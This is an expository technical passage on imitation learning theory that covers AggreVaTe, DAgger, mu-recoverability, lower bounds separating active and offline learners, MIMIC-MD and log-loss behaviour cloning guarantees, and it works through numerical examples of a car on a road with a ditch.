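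AggreVaTe picks t uniformly at random, which samples the terms of the sum in the performance difference lemma, so it trains directly on the quantities that make up the learner's loss. Ross and Bagnell's guarantee for AggreVaTe therefore has no separate factor for how much a mistake adds to the loss. With enough iterations of a no-regret learner, the loss is at most H times the average extra cost-to-go of the best policy in the class, compared with the best action in each state.

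### What cost labels require

AggreVaTe needs cost information that DAgger doesn't. The imitation learner defined at the start never sees rewards, so someone has to measure the cost of each episode or the expert has to estimate it. The expert also has to take control in the middle of an episode, often in a state it would never have entered on its own. AggreVaTe also requires trying bad actions. If the learner tries each of the three actions equally often at 300 bumps, it drives into the ditch about 100 times.

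AggreVaTe also collects data slowly. An episode of 1,000 steps can give DAgger 1,000 labels, but gives AggreVaTe only the cost of one action in one state, and that cost is noisy if the environment is random. When AggreVaTe tries actions at random and fits costs by regression, Ross and Bagnell's bound contains the square root of the regression error, so halving this part of the bound requires cutting the regression error to a quarter. They suggested training with DAgger until the policy is reasonable and then refining it with AggreVaTe.

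Costs are easier to obtain when a program can calculate them from a known correct answer, as in labelling the letters of a word. *Deeply AggreVaTeD* (2017) adapts AggreVaTe to policies trained by gradient descent and relies on a source of near-optimal costs-to-go during training.

Even exact costs-to-go can mislead a learner that is much weaker than its expert, because they are calculated as if the expert will finish the task. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short road between cliffs and a longer, safe one. Suppose the expert needs 5 steps on the short road and 8 on the long one, each step costs 1, and falling off a cliff brings the total to 10. At the fork, the costs-to-go are 5 and 8, so the learner takes the short road. If no policy in its class can stay on that road, its total cost is 10, although it could have driven the long road at a cost of 8. The earlier algorithm SEARN can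 measure the cost by running the learner itself to the end, but Ross and Bagnell considered those extra runs impractical for imitation learning.

Recent work on language models has borrowed AggreVaTe's handover to the expert without its costs. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained small language models to fix software bugs by imitating a larger one. In their DAgger-style version, the teacher and student alternate at random within an episode, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. In their AggreVaTe-style version, the student starts and the teacher finishes. Both train on the teacher's actions. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs, the results were:

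| Training method | 4-billion-parameter student | 8-billion-parameter student |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on successful teacher episodes | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) uses a similar handover to the expert at a random turn, and acknowledges that DAgger's no-regret guarantee doesn't apply. The guarantee concerns the states that the learner reaches by itself, but the training states after the handover come from the expert's actions.

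## What mu-recoverability means

Ross and colleagues introduced a limit on the cost of a single mistake in 2011, as a constant u in one of their theorems, and Rajaraman and colleagues named the condition μ-recoverability ten years later. A problem, meaning a decision process together with its expert, is μ-recoverable if

Vᴱₜ(s) − Qᴱₜ(s, a) ≤ μ for every step t, every state s and every action a.

The left-hand side is the expected reward lost by taking action a once and then following the expert. If the inequality holds for one value of μ, it holds for every larger value, so "the μ of a problem" means the smallest value for which it holds. When the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, μ lies between 0 and H.

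The 2011 condition covers only the states that the learner has some chance of reaching. The later definition covers all states, so μ depends only on the problem and has the same value for every learner.

### From an error rate to a loss

According to the performance difference lemma, the learner's loss is the sum over all steps of the expected gap Vᴱₜ(sₜ) − Qᴱₜ(sₜ, πᴸ(sₜ)), with the states taken from the learner's own episodes. If the learner agrees with the expert at step t, the gap is zero. If it disagrees, the gap is at most μ. Let dₜ be the probability that they disagree at step t. That step then adds at most μ·dₜ to the loss, and d₁ + … + d_H equals H·e, where e is the error rate in the learner's states. This gives

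J(πᴱ) − J(πᴸ) ≤ μ·H·e.

The proof is exact until it replaces each gap with μ. Without that step, the loss equals H·e times the average gap over the learner's mistakes. The bound is therefore close to the true loss when most mistakes are about as bad as the worst one, but much too high when the worst is far worse than the rest.

For a fixed error rate and a constant μ, the bound grows in proportion to the horizon H. If μ is close to H, the bound grows with H², and Ross and colleagues point out that it then offers no improvement over ordinary supervised learning. Behaviour cloning's bound, H²e, has the same form with μ = H, but its e is the error rate in the expert's states, which can be very different from the error rate in the first bound.

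The constant μ also affects how long DAgger has to run. With unlimited data in each iteration, about μH iterations, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, bring the average regret down to about 1/(μH). At least one of the policies then loses at most μH times the sum of this regret and the error of the best policy in hindsight, so the regret adds only a constant to the loss. For H = 100, this means roughly 100 iterations if μ = 1 and 10,000 if μ = 100.

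### A ditch with a way out

On the road with a permanent ditch, a wrong action at step t loses the H − t rewards that follow it. A mistake at the first step loses the most, so μ = H − 1, which is 99 when H = 100.

Now suppose one action leads from the ditch back to the road, and the expert knows which one. A wrong action on the road now adds 1 to the total loss, because the car spends one step in the ditch before the expert drives it out. A wrong action in the ditch also adds 1, because the car stays there for one more step. So μ = 1, however long the episode is.

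Suppose two learners drive this road with H = 100, and each picks a wrong action with probability 0.001 at each step while on the road. The first always takes the exit from the ditch, so it spends an average of about 0.1 steps per episode there and loses about 0.1. The second never takes the exit, so it stays in the ditch until the episode ends and loses about 4.8 on average. μ is 1 for both learners because the environment and the expert are the same.

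This doesn't contradict the bound, because the second learner's error rate in the states it visits is much higher than 0.001. It also disagrees with the expert at every step it spends in the ditch, so it makes about 4.9 mistakes per episode, an error rate of 0.049. The bound μ·H·e is then 4.9, slightly above the true loss because a mistake at the last step adds no loss. Both learners have an error rate of 0.001 on held-out demonstrations, because the expert never enters the ditch.

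A small μ therefore means that the expert can recover from a mistake, but the learner may not have learned how. A learner that picks at random among five actions at every step in the ditch gets out after five steps on average and loses about 0.5. One that always takes the same wrong action there stays in the ditch until the episode ends.

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, made the same point with three small decision processes. The expert can undo a mistake in one step in the first process and in k steps in the second, and it can never undo a mistake in the third. At a fixed error rate e, behaviour cloning can lose on the order of H²e in all three, even where μ = 1. DAgger's loss is on the order of kHe when the expert needs k steps. The road gives a similar pattern for H = 100 and an error rate of 0.001 on the road:

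| Actions needed to leave the ditch | μ | Loss if the learner knows them | Loss if the learner never gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| No way out | 99 | – | 4.8 |

When there is no way out, the learner can only reduce its loss by making fewer mistakes on the road. To lose no more than 0.1, it needs an error rate of about 0.00002, one-fiftieth of the rate needed by a learner that has learned a one-step exit. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) proved in *Of Moments and Matching* that on some problems without recovery, an error rate of κ leads to a loss of at least order κH². On such problems, the error rate has to shrink in proportion to 1/H for the loss to grow only linearly with the horizon.

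Behaviour cloning can learn to recover from mistakes if the demonstrations include recoveries. Suppose gusts of wind sometimes push the expert's car into the ditch, so the recordings show how the expert gets out. Spencer and colleagues bound the loss in such cases. If no state is more than C times as likely under the learner as under the expert, behaviour cloning loses at most C·μ·H·e, where e is now the error rate in the expert's states. With C = 10, μ = 1, H = 100 and e = 0.001, the loss is at most 1. Without the wind, only the learner ever ends up in the ditch, so no finite C exists and the bound doesn't limit the loss.

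### When one mistake is cheap

Ross and colleagues expected μ to be small whenever the expert needs only a few steps to return to roughly the states it would have been in without the mistake. Swamy and colleagues make this condition exact by comparing an arbitrary action followed by k − 1 expert actions with k expert actions in a row. If both always lead to the same distribution of states, a mistake can change the rewards of at most k steps, so with rewards between 0 and 1 it lowers the total reward by at most k. On the road with a one-step exit, the two distributions are the same after k = 2 steps if the next road state doesn't depend on the current one, so the condition guarantees that μ is at most 2. μ is actually 1 because the step on which the mistake happens still earns its reward.

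The effect of a mistake may also fade gradually. If the effect is at most 1 at first and halves at each following step, the total is at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2. If each step instead retains 90% of the effect, the total is at most 10. Neither limit depends on the horizon.

μ measures lost reward, not the number of steps the expert needs to recover. An expert that needs 50 steps to recover and loses 0.02 at each of them has lost only 1. But a driver who misses a turning may end up on a slower road that gives a reward of 0.5 per step instead of 1, with no way back. Even if the expert drives perfectly well on the slower road, missing the turning at the first of 100 steps loses 49.5 in reward. Spencer and colleagues describe this as a problem of branching, where good actions later on can't make up for an early choice that led to a low-reward path instead of a high-reward one.

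### Difficult cases for the definition

Because μ is a maximum, a single state can determine it. Suppose the ditch has a one-step exit everywhere except beside a bridge, where a wrong action puts the car in a river permanently. The car is on the bridge at only one step in 10,000, but this could be the first step, so μ rises from 1 to 99. For a learner that knows the way out of the ditch and has an error rate of 0.001, the bound rises from 0.1 to 9.9, while its actual loss stays at about 0.1. Even a learner that is always wrong on the bridge loses only about 0.6. A large μ is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard, because it shows that a serious mistake is possible but the learner may rarely be in a position to make it.

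μ also depends on how competent the expert is away from its usual path. Suppose the ditch has an exit, but the expert doesn't know about it and just spins the wheels. A mistake at the first step now loses 99 in reward, so μ is 99 on a road where a better expert would have made it 1. In the ditch, no action loses any reward relative to this expert, because the expert earns nothing there.

If the expert does badly everywhere, μ can be small for the whole problem. For example, if an expert steers into the ditch at the first step and stays there, no action can do worse, so μ = 0. The bound then correctly guarantees that every learner will do at least as well as this expert, but it doesn't guarantee that any learner will drive well.

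Rescaling the rewards changes μ without changing the task. If each step on the road earns 0.01 instead of 1, the expert's total over 100 steps falls from 100 to 1, and μ for the permanent ditch falls from 99 to 0.99. The car still cannot leave the ditch, and the learner in the example still loses 4.8% of the expert's reward. A value such as μ = 1 is therefore informative only relative to the total reward available. Rajaraman and colleagues used this kind of rescaling in their lower bound for active learners, multiplying every reward by μ/H to turn a problem with no recovery into a μ-recoverable one.

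Changing the reward can affect μ even more. Ross and colleagues note that μ is at most 1 if the goal is to predict the expert's actions. If each step earns 1 for agreeing with the expert and 0 otherwise, the expert earns 1 per step everywhere, including in the permanent ditch. A wrong action therefore lowers the total reward by exactly 1, so μ = 1. The resulting bound limits the number of disagreements, but doesn't guarantee anything about how long the car stays on the road.

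### Variants of the constant

The definition limits how much worse an action can be than the expert's, but not how much better. Suppose the expert drives on a road that earns 0.5 per step, can get out of the ditch in one step, and never takes a turning onto a motorway that earns 1 per step for the rest of the episode. Leaving the road loses 0.5 of reward, so μ = 0.5. Taking the turning at the first of 100 steps gains 49.5, which doesn't affect μ. Ignoring such gains is reasonable when bounding the loss, because they can only reduce it. Foster and colleagues make this explicit by counting the gap as zero whenever the action is better than the expert's.

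For experts that act at random, they also define a second constant, the largest absolute value of the gap. They call it the signed recoverability constant, although taking the absolute value removes the sign. In the motorway example it is 49.5, which is 99 times the one-sided constant. *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* defines μ-recoverability only with the absolute value, and notes that a one-sided condition would also work, with a slightly worse analysis of the sample complexity. For an optimal expert, both definitions give the same constant, because no action is better than the expert's.

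Continuous actions need a further change. A learner that chooses a steering angle almost never matches the expert exactly, so if every difference counts as a mistake, its error rate is close to 1 and the bound is useless. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, therefore define μ relative to a loss ℓ that measures the difference between two actions. In terms of rewards, their condition is

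Vᴱₜ(s) − Qᴱₜ(s, a) ≤ μ·ℓ(a, πᴱ(s)).

If ℓ is 0 for matching actions and 1 for all others, this is the original definition. If ℓ is the difference in steering angle in degrees, μ is the largest loss per degree of error. With μ = 0.2 and an average error of 0.1 degrees in the states the learner visits, the loss over 100 steps is at most 0.2 × 100 × 0.1 = 2.

Li and Zhang point out that the condition holds if Qᴱ never changes by more than μ per degree. It can also hold without such a limit. Suppose that steering errors of up to 2 degrees are harmless and any larger error puts the car in a ditch permanently. Qᴱ then drops by as much as 99 at the 2-degree threshold, so its change per degree has no limit. The definition still holds with μ = 49.5, because only errors larger than 2 degrees lower Qᴱ, and 99/2 = 49.5.

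All these constants are calculated for one particular reward function, which the imitation learner doesn't know. Swamy and colleagues consider a class of functions that could be the expert's Q, one for each possible reward function, and bound the absolute gap by a single constant for all of them. They call this constant H, but it is not the horizon. On the road with a one-step exit, a mistake changes at most two rewards, so the gap is at most 2 for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. With a permanent ditch, μ is 1 if the reward is for agreeing with the expert and 99 if it is for staying on the road, so a class that contains both needs a constant of at least 99. Swamy and colleagues therefore treat recoverability as a joint property of the expert and the class. A larger class extends the guarantee to more possible rewards, but it may increase the constant.

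### Signs and a different use of the word

Several of these papers use costs instead of rewards. If the cost of a step is 1 minus its reward, a bad action raises the expected cost by as much as it lowers the expected reward, so the condition becomes Q − V ≤ μ with the same μ. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang use rewards but still write the condition as Q − V ≤ μ. Taken literally, this would limit how much better an action can be than the expert's. On the road with a permanent ditch, no action beats the expert's, so μ would be 0. Since the paper's guarantee is proportional to μ, it would then wrongly imply that the learner loses nothing. They describe μ as the cost of recovering from a mistake, so they evidently mean V − Q ≤ μ.

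*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "recoverability" for a different quantity. Its method for training robots, RECON, learns a model of the environment and uses it to decide which unfamiliar states are worth exploring. From each candidate state, RECON simulates five steps of the learner's policy. A classifier trained to distinguish expert behaviour from the learner's then scores the last three steps. The state's recoverability is the best of these scores, converted to a number between 0 and 1. Unlike μ, this number is better when it is higher, and it doesn't depend on rewards or on the expert taking over. For example, a learner that never takes the one-step exit from a ditch should get a low score there if the model is accurate, even though μ is 1.

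## The proved gap between active and offline learners

The bound μ·H·e converts an error rate in the learner's own states into a loss, but it leaves open how small N episodes can make that error rate. Rajaraman and colleagues answered this in 2021 for tabular problems with a deterministic expert. Leaving out constant factors, they proved three results:

- There is an active learner whose expected loss is at most μ|S|H/N on every μ-recoverable problem.
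- If N is at least |S|H, every active learner has an expected loss of at least μ|S|H/N on some μ-recoverable problem.
- If there are at least 3 states and at least H actions, every offline learner has an expected loss of at least min{H, |S|H²/N} on some problem with μ = 1.

With 100 states, a horizon of 100, 100,000 episodes and μ = 1, the active rate is 0.1 and the offline rate is 10, out of a possible reward of 100. The rates differ by a factor of H/μ, which is 100 here and 1 when μ = H. Behaviour cloning attains the offline rate on every tabular problem, recoverable or not, so a small μ doesn't improve the worst case for offline learners.

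### Counting an active learner's mistakes

The proof of the active upper bound follows the no-regret argument for DAgger, with one episode per round:

1. Before episode i, the learner fixes a policy πᵢ using only the earlier episodes. It plays πᵢ for one episode and asks for the expert's action at every step.
2. The share of steps on which πᵢ disagrees with the expert is an unbiased estimate of its error rate in its own states. An estimate from a single episode can be far off, but the proof needs only its expected value.
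3. After N episodes the learner outputs a mixture: before each new episode, it picks one of its N policies at random and plays that policy to the end. The error rate of the mixture is the average of the N error rates, which equals the expected share of disagreements over the whole of training.
4. By the definition of regret, the total number of disagreements in training equals the regret plus the total for the best single policy in hindsight. A tabular learner can choose any policy, including the expert's own, which never disagrees with the expert. The best total is therefore zero, and only the regret remains.

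The fourth step removes the error of the best policy in the class, which is the unknown quantity in Ross and colleagues' reduction. This step relies on realizability, which always holds in a tabular problem.

To limit the regret, Rajaraman and colleagues use entropy-regularised mirror descent, a no-regret algorithm that changes its decisions gradually. For each pair of state and step, the learner keeps one weight per action, all equal at first. Whenever it reaches that pair and learns the expert's action, it multiplies the weight of every other action by e^(−1/2), about 0.61. It then chooses actions with probabilities proportional to their weights. Follow-the-Leader would put all the probability on the action with the fewest recorded errors. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for spreading the probability out, and the learner's probabilities exactly optimise this modified objective.

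With two actions, the probability of choosing the wrong one is 0.5 on the first visit to a pair, then 0.38, 0.27, 0.18 and so on. The expected number of mistakes on that pair totals about 1.6, however often the learner returns. With |A| actions, the expected total for one pair is at most 4 log|A|. There are |S|H pairs, so the learner makes at most 4|S|H log|A| mistakes in training on average, and the mixture has an error rate of at most 4|S| log|A|/N and a loss of at most 4μ|S|H log|A|/N. The published theorem leaves out the factor log|A|, and the last line of its proof also drops μH, evidently by mistake.

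In the numerical example, with 101 actions, the factor 4 log|A| is about 18, which raises the guarantee from 0.1 to 1.8. A simpler learner avoids this factor. It copies the expert's action in every pair of state and step it has already met, and picks any action elsewhere. It can make a mistake in each pair only once, because it then knows the expert's action. Over all 100,000 episodes it makes at most |S|H = 10,000 mistakes, or 0.1 per episode. If each mistake loses at most 1, the mixture loses at most 0.1, with no hidden constant.

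This learner is DAgger in its simplest form, in which the expert never acts. Its training step is Follow-the-Leader, which works here because a deterministic expert always gives the same answer to the same query. The mixture includes the early policies, which are trained on almost no data, but gives them little weight. Even if the first policy disagrees with the expert at all 100 steps, it adds only 0.001 to the average number of mistakes.

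### Why no active learner has a better rate

The active lower bound reuses the 2020 road example, in which a learner that falls into the ditch can never get out. Querying the expert doesn't help there, and every learner can lose on the order of min{H, |S|H²/N}. Multiplying every reward by μ/H limits the total reward of an episode to μ, so no mistake can reduce the total reward by more than μ, and the problem is μ-recoverable. The learner's loss shrinks by the same factor, to the order of min{μ, μ|S|H/N}.

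When N is at least |S|H, the second term is smaller and matches the upper bound up to constants. For smaller N, the bounds no longer match. With 100 states, a horizon of 100, μ = 1 and 1,000 episodes, the upper bound is 10 and the lower bound is 1, so these theorems don't determine the best possible loss there.

With μ = 1, the expert on the rescaled road earns a total reward of only 1 per episode. The road in the offline proof gives the same rate with full-size rewards, so the lower bound does not depend on tiny rewards.

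### An exit that no demonstration shows

For the offline lower bound, Rajaraman and colleagues changed the 2020 road in one respect: at each step, one action leads from the ditch back to the road. The expert knows this recovery action but never drives into the ditch, so no demonstration contains it. The rest of the road stays the same, and the construction picks the exit at random, independently for each step. The argument then runs as follows:

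1. The demonstrations contain no information about the ditch, so at every step there, each of the |A| actions is equally likely to be the exit.
2. The learner meets a road state that is missing from its data in the first half of the episode with a probability on the order of |S|H/N, as in the 2020 proof.
3. In that state its guess is wrong with probability 1 − 1/|A|, and so is each later guess in the ditch. The probability that every guess fails until the episode ends is at least (1 − 1/|A|) to the power H + 1. If |A| is at least H + 1, this is at least 1/4.
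4. When every guess fails, the learner loses at least the second half of the episode's reward, or H/2. Multiplying these quantities gives a loss on the order of |S|H²/N.

The theorem requires H actions and the detailed proof requires H + 1, a negligible difference. A slightly larger discrepancy is in μ. In the published construction, neither the mistake nor the recovery action earns a reward, so one mistake followed by expert play loses 2 units of reward, and μ is 2. Giving the recovery action a reward of 1 makes μ equal to 1. The argument still holds because the learner still earns nothing for a wrong guess in the ditch. The numbers below use this corrected reward.

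With 100 states, 101 actions, H = 100 and N = 100,000, the four steps prove only that the loss is at least about 0.22, because they leave out every episode in which the learner eventually finds the exit. The lowest loss any offline learner can achieve on this road, calculated exactly and averaged over the possible experts, is about 1.3. It would be about 1.8 if the ditch had no exit, so an exit the learner has never seen reduces the loss by only about a quarter.

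An active learner can find all the exits in a single episode. It drives into the ditch at the first step and stays there, asking for the expert's action at each step and playing a different one. After that episode it knows the exit at every later step. It can spend the other 99,999 episodes following the expert, which gives it almost the same road data as the offline learner. At each step it still has a probability of about 0.00036 of meeting an unfamiliar road state and guessing wrong, but it then returns to the road immediately. Each mistake adds 1 to its loss, so its expected loss is about 0.036.

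Both learners have the same gaps in their knowledge of the road, and their losses differ by a factor of about 37 because of one episode in the ditch. The active learner can't avoid its remaining loss, because it sees at most one road state per step in each episode. This loss is on the order of |S|H/N even though the expert earns 100 per episode, so the active lower bound doesn't depend on rewards being small.

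The exact bounds prove a smaller gap than the factor of 100 between the rates of 0.1 and 10. In this example, behaviour cloning's expected error rate is at most 0.00044 at every step, which limits its loss to about 2.2 on any tabular problem. The best offline learner's worst-case loss is therefore between 1.3 and 2.2, while the simple active learner loses at most 0.1, so the proven gap is at least a factor of 13.

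### How many actions the gap needs

The condition on the number of actions stops the learner from escaping by luck. At each step in the ditch, a random guess finds the exit with probability 1/|A|, so a learner that keeps guessing gets out in |A| steps on average, or two steps if there are only two actions. With so few actions, one mistake loses about |A| rewards however long the episode is, and the total loss grows only in proportion to H.

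The next table gives the expected losses on this road for different numbers of actions, with 100 states and N = 100,000. The active learner is the one that spends a single episode in the ditch.

| Number of actions | Offline loss, H = 100 | Offline loss, H = 200 | Active loss, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.036 | 0.072 | 0.018 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.032 |
| 101 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 0.036 |
| 1,001 | 1.7 | 6.6 | 0.036 |

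Doubling the horizon doubles the offline loss when there are two actions and almost quadruples it when there are 1,001. With few actions, the offline learner loses about |A| times as much as the active one. On this road, it loses about nine times as much when there are ten actions. Many tasks have far fewer actions than steps. For example, a game with a ten-button controller and episodes of 1,000 steps doesn't meet the theorem's condition.

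However, a different road produces a quadratic loss with only two actions. In this version, a side road that never rejoins the main one replaces the ditch. At each step on the side road, the expert's action earns 1 and the other action earns 0. The expert earns as much there as on the main road, so a mistake followed by expert play reduces the total reward by exactly 1, and μ = 1. An offline learner has never seen the side road and guesses right there only half the time. It loses half a reward on average at every remaining step, because even correct guesses can't return it to the main road.

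With the same 100 states and 100,000 demonstrations, the offline loss on this road is about 0.46 for H = 100 and 1.8 for H = 200. An active learner that uses one episode on the side road loses about 0.018 for H = 100 and 0.036 for H = 200. The requirement of H actions therefore comes from the construction in the proof. The quadratic loss requires a place where the expert does well, the demonstrations never go, and the learner keeps guessing badly.

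### Separate choices for every state and step

Both roads also depend on an expert whose choices in different states and at different steps are unrelated. Few real experts behave like this. For example, a driver in a ditch steers towards the road at whatever step it happens.

Suppose the expert used the same rule at all 100 steps. The 100,000 demonstrations contain 10 million steps, so each rare road state would appear about 100 times, and the learner would almost certainly know the right action in all of them. It would hardly ever leave the road, so its ignorance of the ditch wouldn't matter. A harder road could use even rarer states, but the learner would then meet them less often too.

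The exit would also be easier to find, because a learner that tried a different action at each step in the ditch would get out within |A| steps. With independent exits, trying the actions in order is no better than guessing at random.

Rajaraman and colleagues were aware of this limit, and in the same paper they give a rate linear in H for offline learners when the expert is linear and uses the same parameters at every step. Foster and colleagues likewise give behaviour cloning's H² rate only for policy classes that treat every step separately, and they accept that querying can still help with those classes.

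The expert must also almost never enter the ditch. If gusts of wind pushed its car into the ditch with probability 0.0001 per step, 100,000 demonstrations would include about ten visits to the ditch at each step. The chance of having no visits at a given step would be about 0.00005, so an offline learner would know nearly all the exits.

### Knowing the transitions instead of asking

An accurate simulator can replace some of the expert's answers. In the known-transition setting, the learner has N demonstrations and knows the starting distribution and every transition probability, but it can't query the expert.

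Rajaraman and colleagues named their 2020 algorithm for this setting MIMIC-MD, where "MD" stands for minimum distance. It works as follows:

1. Divide the demonstrations at random into two halves.
2. Copy the expert's action in every pair of state and step that appears in the first half.
3. Simulate many episodes with these copied actions, stopping whenever an episode reaches a state that the first half doesn't cover at that step. This shows how often the expert visits each state while it remains in familiar ones.
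4. Use the second half to estimate how often the expert visits each state and action after passing through an unfamiliar state.
5. Among all policies that copy the expert on the first half, choose the one whose visits come closest to the estimates from step 4.

No trajectory in the first half of the demonstrations passes through a state missing from that half, so the algorithm needs the second half to learn what happens after such states.

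Behaviour cloning and matching the expert's state frequencies correct each other's weaknesses, as two small examples from Swamy and colleagues show. In the first, the expert's action leads to one of two states with equal probability. Suppose 55 of 100 demonstrations happen to end in the second state. A learner that only matches frequencies may take a wrong action to reproduce the 55%, even though the demonstrations include the expert's action. In the second example, the learner is in a state missing from the demonstrations. Behaviour cloning picks an arbitrary action there, while a learner that matches frequencies picks the one that leads back to demonstrated states.

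*Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) gives a short derivation of MIMIC-MD's rate. The learner can use simulation to estimate the visits through familiar states as accurately as it likes, so only the other visits have a sampling error. The probability that the expert has met an unfamiliar state by step t is at most about |S|t/N. Using N samples to estimate how a total probability m divides among |S| states gives an error of about √(|S|m/N). With m = |S|t/N, this becomes |S|√t/N. Summing over all H steps gives a loss on the order of |S|H^(3/2)/N.

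In the numerical example, there is a probability of up to 0.1 that the expert has met an unfamiliar state by step 100. In such episodes, behaviour cloning may lose the whole reward of that step, which averages to a loss of up to 0.1 across all episodes. MIMIC-MD's estimate for the step has an error of about 0.01. Over the whole episode, MIMIC-MD's rate is 1, halfway on a logarithmic scale between the offline rate of 10 and the active rate of 0.1.

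The same paper proves that no algorithm with known transitions can have a better dependence on H in the worst case, even with only three states. It explains why with a slightly larger example, pictured here as a motorway with a junction. At each step, the car reaches the junction with probability 1/N and otherwise stays on the motorway. At the junction, the expert turns left or right, depending on the step, and the car stays on that road for the rest of the episode. One road earns 1 per step and the other earns nothing, but the learner doesn't know which.

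The learner therefore has to end up on each road about as often as the expert does. But for more than a third of the steps, no demonstration reaches the junction, so the learner doesn't know which way the expert turns there. Each unknown turn shifts the probability of being on the rewarding road by about 1/N. Some shifts are positive and others negative, so they partly cancel, and after H steps their total is about √H/N instead of H/N. An error of this size at every step adds up to H^(3/2)/N.

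This expert sometimes takes the worthless road. If the learner knows that the expert is optimal, it can do better on this example, and its loss grows only linearly in H, up to logarithmic factors. If the transitions are unknown, knowing that the expert is optimal doesn't improve the worst case. The paper left open whether an optimal expert and known transitions always allow a rate of |S|H/N.

MIMIC-MD is also more practical than an exhaustive search for the best match. Its final optimisation is a convex problem, solvable in time polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps. The 2020 analysis allows for approximate solutions and approximate transition probabilities, whose errors add to the loss.

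The value of μ determines whether querying the expert or knowing the transitions gives the better guarantee. The active rate μ|S|H/N equals the known-transition rate when μ = √H, which is 10 for a horizon of 100. At that horizon, if the expert can undo any mistake with a loss of 1, the active rate is better by a factor of ten. On a road with a permanent ditch, where μ is 99, the active rate is 9.9 times the known-transition rate, so an accurate simulator gives a better guarantee than an expert who answers questions.

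## When log loss and shared parameters close the gap

The proved gap between active and offline learners depends on allowing the expert to follow an unrelated rule at each step. Most imitation learners in use don't allow for this. A neural network that steers a car uses the same weights at step 3 as at step 90, so whatever it learns at one step also applies at the others. Foster and colleagues showed that for policies that share parameters across steps, behaviour cloning's loss grows only linearly with the horizon when the expert is deterministic. Their result holds for every value of μ, so it applies even when the expert cannot recover from a mistake.

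The analysis considers a finite list Π of |Π| candidate policies and assumes realizability, which means that the expert's policy is on the list. R is again the largest possible total reward in an episode. It equals H if each step can earn a reward of up to 1, but only 1 if the sole reward is 1 for winning a game.

The older analysis of such a list has two parts. Supervised learning on N demonstrations reduces the average error rate in the expert's states to about log|Π|/N, and a policy with error rate e can lose up to RHe in reward. Together these bound the loss by about RH·log|Π|/N, which is quadratic in H when R = H. Foster and colleagues point out that each part is tight by itself. For example, longer demonstrations needn't lower the error rate, because the steps of one episode may be nearly identical and repeat the same information. But the two parts have different worst cases, so the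 combined bound can greatly overstate the loss.

### Counting bad episodes

The same error rate can come from mistakes spread over many episodes or concentrated in a few. With H = 100, a learner has an error rate of 0.001 if it disagrees with the expert at a single step in one episode in ten, or at all 100 steps in one episode in a thousand. A learner can lose at most R in any episode, so if R = 100, its average loss per episode is at most 10 in the first case and at most 0.1 in the second.

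Foster and colleagues therefore work with p, the probability of a bad episode in Syed and Schapire's sense: one in which the learner and the expert would choose differently at least once. When all the candidate policies are deterministic, the argument has four steps:

1. Take any episode in which the two policies agree throughout. Its probability is a product of transition probabilities, which is the same whether the expert or the learner is acting. The good episodes therefore have the same total probability under both policies, and so do the bad ones.
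2. As in Syed and Schapire's proof, only the bad episodes can cause a loss, of at most R each, so the total loss is at most R·p.
3. A policy with bad-episode probability p fits all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−pN). There are at most |Π| such policies, so the chance that any policy with p above log(|Π|/δ)/N fits all the data is at most δ.
4. Behaviour cloning picks a policy that fits every demonstration, and at least one exists because the expert's is on the list. With probability at least 1 − δ, its loss is therefore at most R·log(|Π|/δ)/N.

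Syed and Schapire then replaced p with its upper limit He, which introduced the extra factor of H. Foster and colleagues keep p and estimate it directly from whole trajectories.

The first step removes error compounding from the calculation. In the earlier ten-step road example, the learner's error rate was 0.1 in the expert's states but ranged from 0.065 to 0.41 in its own. The probability of a bad episode is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, whether the expert or the learner is driving. Further mistakes in the ditch don't raise this probability, because the episode already counts as bad. The resulting bound on the loss is 6.5, compared with a true loss of 4.14.

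### Log loss as maximum likelihood

A neural network usually gives a probability to each action, so it rarely fits the demonstrations exactly. The standard training method minimises the log loss, which is the sum, over all recorded steps, of the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gave to the expert's action. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, 0.5 adds 0.69, and 0.01 adds 4.6. Developers pre-train language models the same way, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action.

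The probability of a trajectory is the product of its transition probabilities and the probabilities that the policy gives to its actions. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the transition terms are the same for every policy. Minimising the log loss therefore selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable, which is maximum likelihood estimation.

The theory of maximum likelihood limits the Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's distributions over trajectories. If P(τ) and Q(τ) are the probabilities of trajectory τ under the two policies, the squared distance is

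D² = Σ ( √P(τ) − √Q(τ) )², summed over all trajectories τ.

D² is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no trajectory in common. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy with the smallest log loss has D² ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/N.

For a deterministic learner, D² is exactly 2p. The good episodes cancel, and the bad episodes of each policy contribute p because the other policy never produces them. For a learner that acts at random, Foster and colleagues prove that p is at most 4D², which gives

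J(πᴱ) − J(πᴸ) ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/N.

The constant 8 can be reduced to 2 by showing that p ≤ D². Let q be the probability that the learner assigns to all the expert's actions in an episode. Then D² = 2 − 2E[√q] and p = 1 − E[q], where both expectations are over the expert's episodes. The bound follows because √q ≤ (1 + q)/2.

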